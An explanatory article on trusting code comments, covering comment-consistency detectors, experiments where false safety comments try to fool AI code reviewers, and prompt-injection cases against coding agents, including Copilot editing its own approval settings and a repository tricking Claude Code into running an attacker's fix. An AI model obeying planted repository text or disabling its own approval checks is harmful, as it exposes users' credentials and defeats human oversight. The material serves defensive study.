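The score ranked an accurate comment above an inaccurate one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest improvement, and the figure excludes comments that were wrong only about what the programmer intended. But the approach can show exactly which statement is false. According to one generated comment, much like the one in `find_user`, a method would return `null` for an unknown column. The model wrote a test for this, and the test failed because the method threw an exception.

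False alarms came from bad tests. For example, one comment marked a method as deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using it, and the model incorrectly inferred that calling the method would have no effect. The method still worked, so the test failed even though the comment was accurate.

### Checking the tests with a second implementation

CASCADE, the tool that Kiecker and colleagues built, tries to recognise bad tests by writing the function a second time.

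1. A language model lists the behaviour that the documentation describes and writes a test for each item.
2. The tool runs the tests on the original code. If none fails, it reports nothing and stops.
3. If at least one fails, the model receives the class with the method's body removed and writes a new body from the documentation.
4. The tool runs the same tests on the new code and compares the two sets of results.

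Each test has four possible combinations of results. The last column shows how each combination could arise for `find_user`, where the model would presumably write new code that returns `None` for an unknown user.

| Original code | New code | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Both versions agree with the test, so it reveals no mismatch | A known user's record comes back |
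| Fail | Fail | The test is probably wrong | The test expects an empty string for an unknown user |
| Fail | Pass | The documentation promises something that the original code doesn't do | The test expects `None` for an unknown user |
| Pass | Fail | The new code is probably wrong | The new code returns `None` even for known users |

CASCADE reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the original code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse. The second condition excludes new code that breaks something the original did correctly, because such code is poor evidence about the rest of the documentation.

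On the 71 wrong descriptions and their 71 corrected versions, each condition removed false alarms, but it removed correct warnings too.

| Condition for a warning | Correct warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the original code | 41 | 27 |
| A test also goes from fail to pass | 17 | 3 |
| In addition, no test goes from pass to fail | 15 | 2 |

The full method had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21, so it missed almost four out of five mismatches. It missed most of these because the tests didn't compile or didn't try an input that would reveal the mismatch. Kiecker and colleagues accepted the low recall because developers stop using tools that waste their time. The first row might suit an agent better, since an agent can investigate a doubtful warning before bothering anyone, but none of these studies tested this.

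The 0.88 precision also comes from a test set in which half the descriptions were wrong. When the researchers used nine accurate descriptions for every wrong one, which is closer to a real project, precision fell to 0.39. It fell because nine times as many accurate descriptions could trigger a false alarm while the number of real mismatches stayed the same, not because CASCADE judged individual methods less well. Any detector's precision falls as mismatches become rarer, so a figure from a balanced test set is a poor guide to what share of warnings will be right in ordinary use.

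The results on real software were similar. In the nine projects for which the paper lists confirmed finds, CASCADE checked 7,756 functions in Java, C# and Rust and gave 74 warnings, of which 30 were correct. Most of these runs used GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model. The researchers considered 17 of the 30 too minor to report. They reported the other 13, all previously undocumented, to the maintainers, who have since fixed 10.

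The confirmed mismatches included errors in both documentation and code. For `startsWithAny`, the developers corrected one word of the documentation. In Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, a method was documented as returning random numbers across the full range of a 64-bit integer, but a rounding error in the code made it crash near the top of that range. CASCADE's pattern of passes and failures is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the documentation or the code is wrong.

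The technique also needs a project that builds and runs. Kiecker and colleagues originally found 107 methods with wrong documentation, but could get only 71 of them working. An agent has most of what it needs if it can already run the project's tests, but not if it is only reviewing a file.

### Consistent but incomplete

A comment can pass all of these checks and still leave out what an agent needs to know. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a function, `soft_br`, whose whole docstring is "Soft breaks". Nothing in the code contradicts the docstring, but the function also changes two settings that affect how other functions format text, and a reader would have to search a file of more than 1,000 lines to learn this.

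Eghbali and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a language model must be able to rebuild the function from its documentation and the rest of the file. Their tool, Documentary, has a model write the function from the docstring, compares the result with the original, and adds whatever was missing to the docstring, repeating this up to five times by default. It produced a sufficient docstring for 53.4% of functions, as measured by the projects' own tests.

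This standard conflicts with DocPrism's, which deliberately discards omissions. Someone looking for false statements would have to sort through too many omissions if they were included, but an agent that has to predict a function's behaviour without reading it needs the missing details. Documentary also assumes that the existing code is correct, so if the team wanted `find_user` to return `None`, it would replace the only statement of that intention with an accurate description of the `KeyError`.

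### What no detector can check

Every method here compares a comment with something in the repository, such as the code, its behaviour when it runs, or its version history. These methods cannot check comments about things outside the repository.

Comments that give reasons are the clearest case of comments that tests cannot check. A test can confirm that a function sorts its output, but not why anyone wanted it sorted. Kang and colleagues found a related problem in a Java library for compressed files. The programmer's comment listed four supported compression methods, while the generated comment allowed every method in a longer list. Nothing in the Java method or its class showed that the generated comment was wrong. Kang and colleagues saw no way to check claims of intent automatically, so someone would have to ask a developer.

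Claims about history are only partly checkable. ReCite can establish that a function existed in January 2010 and disappeared in April, because the repository records both. But if a comment says the team tried a faster method and gave it up because it confused customers, the repository may contain no trace of the attempt. A commit message might repeat the explanation, but the same person probably wrote both, so it would add little independent support.

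Other comments describe systems outside the repository, such as a payment service that accepts at most ten requests a second. Even if the code stays within that limit, this shows only that a programmer once believed the limit existed.

Detectors can also mistake such comments for false ones. One comment in Tesseract explained that a routine was meant to be used with another routine. DocPrism looked for this joint use inside the function, didn't find it, and reported an inconsistency. Of DocPrism's 194 false alarms, 31 came from comments like this, about a function's surroundings or the conditions for using it. An agent that deleted every flagged comment would lose some of this information and could not recover it from the code.

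## Do false safety claims in comments mislead AI code reviewers?

Some comments that no detector can check make claims about security, such as that another team has audited a function or that a different server filters the function's input. If the claim is false and an AI reviewer believes it, the reviewer may approve code with a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often this happens.

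### A test with 100 vulnerable programs

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability. Fifty were in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Thornton then varied the comments without changing the code.

| Kind of comment | Programs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Accurate, with warnings about the vulnerability | 100 |
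| Neutral, with no mention of security | 100 |
| Misleading about what the code does | 100 |
| False claims that the code is safe | 100 |
| Detailed false records of a security review | 30 |
| Long comments on harmless parts of the code, to draw attention away from the vulnerable part | 30 |
| False technical arguments that cite real standards | 30 |

Eight models reviewed the programs. A script counted a vulnerability as detected if the model's answer contained a keyword for that type of flaw. The main comparison was between programs with no comments and the same programs with comments that made false safety claims. In the table, "lost" counts the vulnerabilities that a model caught only without the comments, and "gained" counts those it caught only with them.

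| Model | No comments | False safety claims | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

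Detection fell by at most about four percentage points and rose by up to five. (Thornton reports the range as −5% to +4%, but those figures are changes in the share of vulnerabilities missed, so a minus sign means better detection.) None of the changes was statistically significant. Thornton tested whether chance could explain the split between detections lost and gained, ignoring programs with the same result both times. DeepSeek Chat had the most lopsided result by this test, a 1 to 5 split, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

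The test could easily have missed a small effect in any one model. Even if a model had lost five detections and gained none, the result would have been just short of significance, although Thornton considers a five-point loss large enough to matter in practice. More reassuringly, the eight models together lost 48 detections and gained 53 with the false claims, so the claims had no consistent effect in either direction.

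Many of the individual changes may be random, because Thornton ran each combination only once and a model's answers can vary between runs. Chance is less likely to explain the results for one Java program, where three models caught a flaw in a multi-step permission check when the code had no comments but missed it when the false comments were included.

The three more elaborate kinds of deception worked no better than plain false claims. Thornton tested them only on the first 30 programs, which included no Java and were easier, so at first they seemed to help the reviewers by 2 to 11 points. Without comments, the models caught 98.0% of the flaws in those 30 programs and 90.5% in the rest.

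This result is much better than what Lam and colleagues found when they paired false comments with questions about a program's output. Thornton suggests that reviewers recognise many vulnerabilities as familiar patterns. A database query assembled from raw user input looks dangerous regardless of the comment above it, whereas predicting an output requires following every step. The models missed some flaws that lack such a pattern, with or without comments. For example, four of the five commercial models overlooked a login check whose running time leaks information about the secret.

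The experiment has several other limits. One person wrote all the programs, each far simpler than a real project. The comments stayed fixed, so Thornton did not test an attacker who adapts to a particular reviewer. Newer models have replaced the ones tested. Because every program was vulnerable and Thornton did not count false alarms, a reviewer that reported many possible problems in every file could have scored well.

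### Four defences

Thornton then tested four defences on four of the commercial models.

1. Comment stripping removes all comments before the review.
2. Two-pass review runs the model with comments and again without them, and keeps every vulnerability found in either pass.
3. A static-analysis cross-check gives the model the findings of a static analyser and asks it to verify them.
4. Comment screening searches for suspicious phrases and adds a warning to the model's instructions.

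| Defence | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | All four | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | – | – |
| Comment stripping | 96.9% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 93.2% | 30% |
| Two-pass review | 97.2% | 94.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 35% |
| Static-analysis cross-check | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 47% |
| Comment screening | 96.9% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 0% |

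The cross-check did best, with 97.2% for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and 96.6% for the other two, but the study's design favoured it. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every vulnerability, so the analyser always had something useful to report. Its findings also named the type of flaw, and a model could match the keyword that counted as a detection just by repeating that name.

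The table's percentages are also hard to compare with the first row. The defence tests covered several kinds of deceptive comment, apparently including those tried only on the 30 easier programs. This would explain why screening scored higher than no defence for three of the four models even though it recovered none of the earlier misses. The recovery figures are also uncertain because they are based on 57 earlier misses, about twice as many as the first row implies.

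An analyser will often report nothing on real code. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) cites a test in which six analysers for C each missed between 47% and 80% of 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 real programs. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects, using a score out of 100 that mainly rewards finding flaws. The best rule-based analyser scored 17.7 and the best general-purpose language model scored 51.7. Pellew and Raza sell the scanner that ranked first, but they published their data and scoring code. A cross-check can therefore add findings to a review, but an empty report is weak evidence that the code is safe.

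### Why removing comments costs something

Thornton advises against stripping comments to protect agents from false ones, because detection fell from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek Chat and from 92.0% to 91.0% for Sonar Pro. Thornton attributes the loss to missing context that weaker models need.

These numbers only weakly support that explanation. Thornton stripped the deceptive comments, and 89.0% is exactly what DeepSeek Chat scored on code without comments. The drop may be the earlier, non-significant difference in reverse.

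Rahman and Sakib (2026), in *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, give stronger evidence that stripping comments can remove useful information. They and their colleagues wrote a program that transfers assets between blockchains and made four vulnerable versions, each missing a necessary security check. Five open models, one of them run in two modes, reviewed each version 100 times per setup. The models identified the missing check in 24% of runs without comments and in 60% with the program's original comments. Llama 3.3 70B identified it in 1 of 400 runs without comments and in 188 of 400 with them.

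The gain came from comments that described the missing check. One of the four versions had no such comment, and there the number of correct diagnoses fell from 30 to 20 out of 600. The comments had partly revealed the answer, so the benefit should be smaller when reviewing ordinary code.

Still, the result shows why a security reviewer might need comments, since a missing check leaves no suspicious line in the code. For example, the code may compare an account with the administrator's and look complete, although it never verifies that the administrator approved the request. A comment stating that approval is required gives the reviewer a rule to test the code against, much as iComment used comments about locks to find bugs.

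Rahman and Sakib also measured false alarms, which Thornton did not. When the code had no comments, five of the six setups reported a vulnerability in at least 93% of reviews of the secure version. Some of those reports may have been about real weaknesses that the researchers hadn't planted, but a reviewer that flags almost everything doesn't help much in deciding which code to fix.

### The opposite result

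*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites July 2026 work that got the opposite result from Thornton's using comments tailored to the detectors. That work also found that withholding unverifiable comments from the detector helped more than telling it to distrust them.

The two results can both be right, since Thornton says the experiment didn't test adaptive attackers. Thornton's findings are a reasonable guide to generic false claims, including honest mistakes, but they don't show that a reviewer is safe from someone determined to deceive it.

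The conflicting advice on defences can be partly reconciled, because an agent can use comments to understand what the code should do and still make one security check without them. Thornton's two-pass review works this way, but it doubles the cost and, because it keeps the findings of both passes, includes the false alarms from both.

The evidence on telling a model to distrust comments is mixed. In Thornton's test, the five commercial models lost 14 detections with an ordinary prompt and 4 with a prompt that labeled all comments untrusted. But they also gained 13 detections with the ordinary prompt, so chance may account for many of the 14 losses.

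### How far do reviewers trust a tool's report?

Giving the reviewer a static analyser's findings may be the best defence, but those findings can be wrong. Liu and Gao tested what happens then, using functions from real C and C++ projects before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. They built an analyser that lists risky operations, such as reading from an array, and notes which safety checks protect each one. They replaced some of the true notes with two types of false note. A false assurance described a check that the vulnerable version lacked, and a false alarm denied that a check in the fixed version existed or worked.

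True notes raised accuracy by only about two points for the two models tested on this question, which could be chance. False assurances had a larger effect. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven models added later lost between 13 and 19 points.

False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%. The model typically went to the line in question, found the check and concluded that the comment was wrong. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, which gave it no reason to look.

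Accuracy alone can hide this behaviour, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note shifted the verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes
- alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes
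- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

An asymmetry of zero would mean that the model followed false assurances and false alarms equally. For the seven later models, the average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so verdicts moved away from the false alarms on average. The average asymmetry was +0.16, and it was positive for six of the seven models.

The models could often have caught the false assurances. When asked only to check each note against the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. Getting it to check during a review was harder. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but on new functions the gain was only seven points and not statistically significant.

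A separate verification step was more reliable. One call to the model checked every note, and a second call reviewed the function, given a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained six points, which could be chance. Deleting all assurances did not help when they were false, and it lowered accuracy by ten points when they were true, a similar kind of loss to that from stripping useful comments.

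The prompt introduced these notes as static analysis, not comments, and described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which gave the models a reason to trust them. Liu and Gao tested the models on single functions, mostly with extended reasoning turned off. An agent that can open other files may do better.

### Reports an agent obtains and reports a comment asserts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested something closer to a comment that claims a tool was run. They added one sentence to the prompt stating that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable, but gave no findings to support it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when told the code was vulnerable than when told it was safe. Its false alarm rate also rose by 32 points, so the sentence made it more likely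 to flag code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. GPT-5.2 moved about nine points in the opposite direction.

One reason the effect was larger than in Thornton's test may be that the sentence was in the prompt rather than in a comment. Another may be the kind of flaw. Shahriar and colleagues found that, across models, such statements had less influence on flaws with a recognisable pattern than on flaws that require reasoning about the program's state. Thornton's programs all contained flaws that static analysers could recognise.

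An agent that runs an analyser itself has the command, the version of the code it checked, and the output. A comment reporting a clean scan provides none of these. Anyone who can edit the file could have written it, and even an honest comment becomes stale when the code changes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) separates three claims an AI agent makes when it reports a tool's result: that the tool ran, that it returned a certain result, and that the description of the result is accurate. A comment about a scan makes the same claims, and each can be false independently of the others.

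Models don't draw this distinction reliably. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models wrong results for arithmetic problems. The models adopted 40.2% of the wrong results when they had called a code-running tool themselves, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The source made little difference for web searches and reports from other AI agents. The setups also differed in whether the model had a tool, so trust may not explain the whole gap.

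*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) found no advantage for tool results in an artificial lookup task. Claude Opus 5 followed a false record in 57 of 60 trials when the record arrived as a tool result and in all 60 when it was ordinary text in the user's message. Nothing in the task showed that the record was false, so following it was not unreasonable. In a separate run, the model had a tool for checking records against a reliable source. It used the tool every time and followed none of the 96 false records.

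Comments also reach a coding agent as tool output, so the agent should consider which tool produced the text rather than rely on the message's format. If the agent opens a file and finds a comment reporting a clean scan, the file-reading tool has shown only that the comment exists. The agent can run the scanner itself or, if that isn't possible, review the code as though nobody had scanned it.

Running the tool doesn't settle the question either. The agent must confirm that the tool examined the right code, since Mehtiyev and colleagues saw agents run a stale test command that tested nothing and still appeared to succeed. Even then, a clean result covers only the kinds of flaw the scanner can recognise.

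## Should an agent obey instructions it finds in comments?

A false comment misleads an agent about the code. The agent may then write a caller that tests for `None`, or approve a flawed function, but it is still working on the user's task. An instruction in a comment can add another task. Whether the agent should act on it depends on whether someone entitled to direct the agent wants it done.

A claim in a comment can have the same effect as a command. An agent trying to get the tests to pass will probably run the setup script after reading either the command "Run the setup script before the tests" or the claim "The tests fail unless the setup script has run." Xu and Wu note that text from a tool can guide an agent that has no instruction on the matter. For example, the agent may try the fix that an error message proposes. A model trained only to disregard commands in files could still take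 the same action in response to a claim.

### How text in a repository reaches an agent's tools

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens. Markers show which text came from the user and which from a tool, and training on the instruction hierarchy teaches the model to obey the user first. This is a learned tendency, so the model usually disregards instructions in comments but can still follow one, unlike a lexer, which drops every comment.

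When a chatbot without tools fails this way, the user gets a bad answer. A coding agent can also run programs, often on a programmer's own computer and with the programmer's permissions. It may be able to read passwords, access keys and private code. If planted text leads the model to request a harmful command, the surrounding software may run it as though the user had wanted it. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, not a password. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the opportunities for attack grow as agents gain more tools and draw on more outside data.

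On a public project, anyone can usually report a bug or propose a change, and most programs include libraries written by strangers. At least one reviewer has normally approved the comments in the main copy of a well-run project, but comments in a proposed change or a newly downloaded library may not have been read by anyone the user knows.

In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a vulnerability in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773). Text in a source file, or in other material that Copilot read, could lead it to change its own settings so that it stopped asking for approval before running commands. The approval step offered little protection because Copilot could edit the file that controlled it.

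A disclosure in April 2026 described attacks on three coding agents connected to GitHub, a code-hosting site. The attackers put their text in pull requests (proposed changes) and issues (bug reports and requests), not in source comments. The case is good evidence that agents sometimes obey strangers, but it doesn't show how often they obey source comments.

In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated an attack that needed no obviously hostile text. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes how Claude Code hit a routine error while setting up an ordinary-looking Python project and ran the suggested fix, which gave the attacker control of the developer's account on the machine. The final harmful command was not in the repository beforehand, so a scanner or human reviewer would have found little to object to.

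### What developers of models and agents have published

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model must treat instructions in tool output as "information" unless someone has delegated authority to them, as a user implicitly does for relevant comments when asking for a new feature. OpenAI gives the model four options:

- ignore an instruction that is clearly unrelated to the task
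- follow one that is clearly intended and low risk
- ask the user about one that may be intended but could have serious side effects
- otherwise make a best guess, and state the assumption prominently in the final answer.

The model should also consider where the text came from and how much the user probably knows about it. In OpenAI's example, an AGENTS.md file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. By the same reasoning, a comment in the team's own module should count for more than an identical comment in a library the agent has just downloaded.

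OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) presents a version reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports an updated chain of command and a new subsection on using context to work out what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new and old versions "philosophically and practically similar", but objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

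The wording on comments may therefore have changed, though the basic rule seems unlikely to have been reversed. Models also may not always follow published rules. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

According to eWeek's summary, Anthropic's sandboxing guidance recommends restricting which files and networks an agent can reach, to limit the damage if someone takes control of it.

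GitHub's coding agent launched in May 2025 with similar limits. It could save changes only to branches it had created, could reach only approved internet addresses, and needed a person's permission before its changes set off automated workflows. These limits apply whether or not the model recognises a planted instruction.

### Directions worth following

An agent that refused every instruction in a comment would often do poor work, because programmers use comments to record requirements that the code doesn't show. Some of these comments are for other programmers, and others are for tools such as linters, which check code for style problems and likely mistakes.

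| Direction in a comment | Why the user might want the agent to follow it | What the agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Generated file, do not edit" | Another program will overwrite any changes made by hand | Whether the project contains that program and its input |
| "Update the schema when you change this" | Other software relies on a matching description | Whether the schema exists and covers this code |
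| A directive that turns off one linter warning | Somebody may have examined the warning and accepted the code | Whether the reason still applies |

An agent can act on all three without giving the comment any authority. Suppose a second comment above `find_user` is an instruction to programmers to update the project's API schema after any change, and a user asks the agent to make the function return `None` for unknown users. The agent opens the schema and finds an error listed for that case. Changing only the function would make the schema wrong, and the user presumably wants a complete change, so the agent has a good reason to update the schema. It would have had the same reason if it had found the schema without the comment.

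The linter directive needs more caution because, like a comment that reports a clean security scan, it is weak evidence that the code is safe. Leaving it in place is usually harmless, since it affects only one warning in one tool. An agent reviewing the code for vulnerabilities can run the linter with the directive disabled and judge the warning itself.

Delegated authority also covers only the purpose the user gave it for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a customer service assistant to adapt its style to a customer's written preferences, which include a closing phrase and a demand for whatever shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should use the phrase but refuse a request for free shipping, because the company delegated only matters of style. Similarly, when a user asks an agent to change `find_user`, relevant comments can influence how the agent makes the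 change, but they don't authorize unrelated work.

A comment can't widen its own authority either. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should not let lower-ranking text affect how it interprets higher-ranking rules, whether that text is a command, a moral appeal or an argument. A comment saying that the project's owner has approved an action is almost no evidence that the owner did, since whoever wrote the instruction could have written the approval too.

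Some harmless directions mainly benefit people other than the user. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes two Linux projects that wanted to identify AI-written changes nobody had reviewed. NetworkManager's AGENTS.md directs agents to include in their messages an unusual word that automated checks can find. An agent working on systemd must add a note to the project's README, and a person must delete the note to confirm they have reviewed the change.

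Neither action does any damage, and someone who submits work to a project can be expected to accept its rules for contributions, even if they might prefer not to have their contribution identified in this way. An agent could reasonably comply and mention this in its reply. Churchill also points out that the traps work because agents do what the file directs, and that an attacker who could edit the file would benefit from the same obedience.

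### Where the reasoning stops

An agent should not treat a comment as the user's consent to an action that requires new permissions, uses secrets, contacts an outside network or goes beyond the task. A user who asks for a repair to one function has given no sign of wanting any of these. The possible harm is also much greater than the inconvenience of asking.

Suppose a user needs one minute to answer a question and 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to replace stolen access keys. Acting on such comments without asking would save time overall only if fewer than one in 2,400 were planted. An agent can't reliably know the true rate, and attackers would have a reason to plant more of these comments if they knew agents obeyed them.

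An instruction can also be relevant to the task and still dangerous. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about eligibility for a tax credit, and the assistant finds a web page that offers instant verification. The page's suggested web address would include the user's social security number and income. Opening that address might answer the question but would send private data to an unknown site, so the assistant should look for a safer source.

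Explicit delegation has limits too. OpenAI describes a user who tells an assistant to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki page. An attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should ask the user to confirm before changing anything, since the user may not have seen the altered page. Similarly, a programmer who asks an agent to follow a project's comments probably hasn't read all of them.

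### How well do models recognise planted instructions?

Published evaluations show that models often fail to recognise planted instructions, although the results vary widely. Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University created 696 malicious variants of six issues from two Python projects. Attacks using these variants succeeded 79% of the time, according to Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026). In these attacks, the user has asked the agent to fix the issue, so the agent already has some reason to heed the issue's text. An unrelated instruction in a source comment might succeed less often.

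eWeek cites another study, in which researchers tried 314 injections on AI coding editors. Success rates for running malicious commands in GitHub Copilot and Cursor reached 84%. That is the highest rate they found, not an average.

Some models have scored much better on other tests. Zencoder's *A Benchmark Breakthrough* reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single attack attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro, and 12.6% against GPT-5.1 Thinking. Newer models have replaced all three. The evaluations also used different attacks and definitions of success, so the gap between 4.7% and 79% doesn't measure how much better one model is than another.

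Even a 4.7% success rate leaves a lot of risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack may resist similar ones. But an attacker can also learn from each failure and change the next attempt. A January 2026 review of 78 studies, also cited by eWeek, found that attacks adapted in this way can get past many published defences.

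Training on the instruction hierarchy has not solved the problem. In July 2026, McCauley, Kan and Martin published a benchmark that tests whether models prioritise system instructions, user messages and tool output in the right order. Daniel Vaughan reports in *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026) that models still depart from that order.

Better recognition would help, but some harmful actions look ordinary until their consequences appear. Programmers run setup scripts all the time. In the 0DIN demonstration, the agent was following a documented step to fix a real error, and a model looking for suspicious wording would have found little.

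### What limits the harm when recognition fails?

Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Security Is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, who argue that a system should treat the model as untrusted. Software outside the model would enforce limits on the model's actions, using principles that operating systems have relied on for decades. A planted comment might still lead the model to request a harmful action, but it could not change what the software allows.

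The main limits are least privilege, sandboxing and human approval. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Sandboxing means running the agent in an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and often from most of the internet.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Use of credentials the task doesn't need | The agent misuses the access it has |
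| File isolation | Reading or changing files outside the project | The agent damages the project itself |
| Network isolation | Sending data to, or fetching programs from, unapproved addresses | Data leaves through an approved address |
| Human approval | Risky actions that a person notices and refuses | The person approves without understanding the action |

To repair `find_user`, an agent has to read the project, edit a few files and run the tests. It doesn't need passwords for the company's servers, and it probably doesn't need the internet once the project's libraries are installed. Without access to either, it couldn't leak the passwords even if it obeyed a planted instruction to send them somewhere.

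File and network isolation work best together. Network isolation alone would let an agent alter a file elsewhere on the computer, which could later run outside the sandbox, and file isolation alone would let it send the project's private code to a stranger.

It can be hard to decide where software should check an agent's actions, because the same model reads untrusted text and writes the commands. For example, a rule that lets the agent run tests also lets it run any code those tests contain. A list of approved commands is therefore a poor substitute for a sandbox, which restricts what a command can do while it runs.

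Human approval is most useful for a small number of consequential actions. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of confirming everything. But fewer prompts mean that more depends on automated checks, which can also fail. By August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on this mode that he says worked 80% of the time.

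The agent must not be able to change its own approval settings, as the 2025 Copilot vulnerability showed. eWeek also recommends keeping a log of the agent's actions. After an attack, a log can help a team find out which files changed and which keys to replace, though it won't stop the attack.

None of these limits makes the agent's finished code safe. A planted instruction could lead the agent to weaken a security check in a project it has permission to edit. The altered code might later run on a company's servers, with real customer data and no sandbox. Someone still has to review the change, preferably with tests or tools that the agent could not modify.

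How safely an agent can follow instructions in comments also depends on where it is working. OpenAI expects a model to behave differently when its terminal controls a user's personal computer than when it controls a disposable sandbox. In a sandbox with no secrets and no network access, the agent can run a setup script named in a comment and at worst lose the session's work. On a programmer's laptop that holds access keys, it should read the script first and ask the user about anything the task doesn't explain.

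## What was Trojan Source, and how did compilers and editors respond?

In November 2021, Boucher and Anderson, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, disclosed in *Trojan Source* that the code a reviewer sees on screen can differ from what the compiler processes. They created this difference by putting invisible characters in comments and quoted text, and made it work in 12 languages, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python.

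The comment in `find_user` is false, but it is clearly a comment. In a Trojan Source attack, a reviewer can't tell from the screen which text is comment and which is code.

### Stored order and displayed order

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. A file stores those numbers in logical order, roughly the order in which someone would read the text aloud. English appears on screen in the same order, from left to right. Over 200 modern languages are written from right to left, according to a list cited in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions*. Hebrew and Arabic are two of them, but numbers within their text run from left to right, and a line may also contain English words. Software uses a set of rules called the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm to decide where each character goes.

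The rules can't always put text in the order the writer intended. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (UTS #55; Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's guidance on program text, gives the example of an Arabic sentence meaning "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both names in Latin letters. If software lays the line out from left to right, "Google" appears on the right, where a reader of Arabic starts, so the sentence seems to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

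Writers can correct this with invisible bidirectional control characters. An opening control sets the direction of the text after it, and a closing control ends its effect. If a writer puts a right-to-left pair around the letters a, b and c, the screen shows c, b, a, but the file still stores them as a, b, c. By nesting these pairs, a writer can display a line's characters in almost any order. An unclosed control stops working at the end of the line.

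### Why the attack needs comments and strings

Compilers read a file in its stored order and don't apply the display rules. In most languages, a control character in ordinary code causes an error because the lexer can't turn it into a valid token. But the lexer ignores the contents of comments, and it accepts almost any character in a string literal, which is quoted text that the program uses as data. An attacker can put control characters in either place and the program will still compile.

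Unicode's display rules do not depend on where a comment or string ends. A GCC engineer writing for Red Hat (2022) traces the problem to the way Unicode arranges text by lines and paragraphs, while a C compiler divides it into tokens, comments and strings. A control character inside a comment can therefore change where code after the comment appears on screen.

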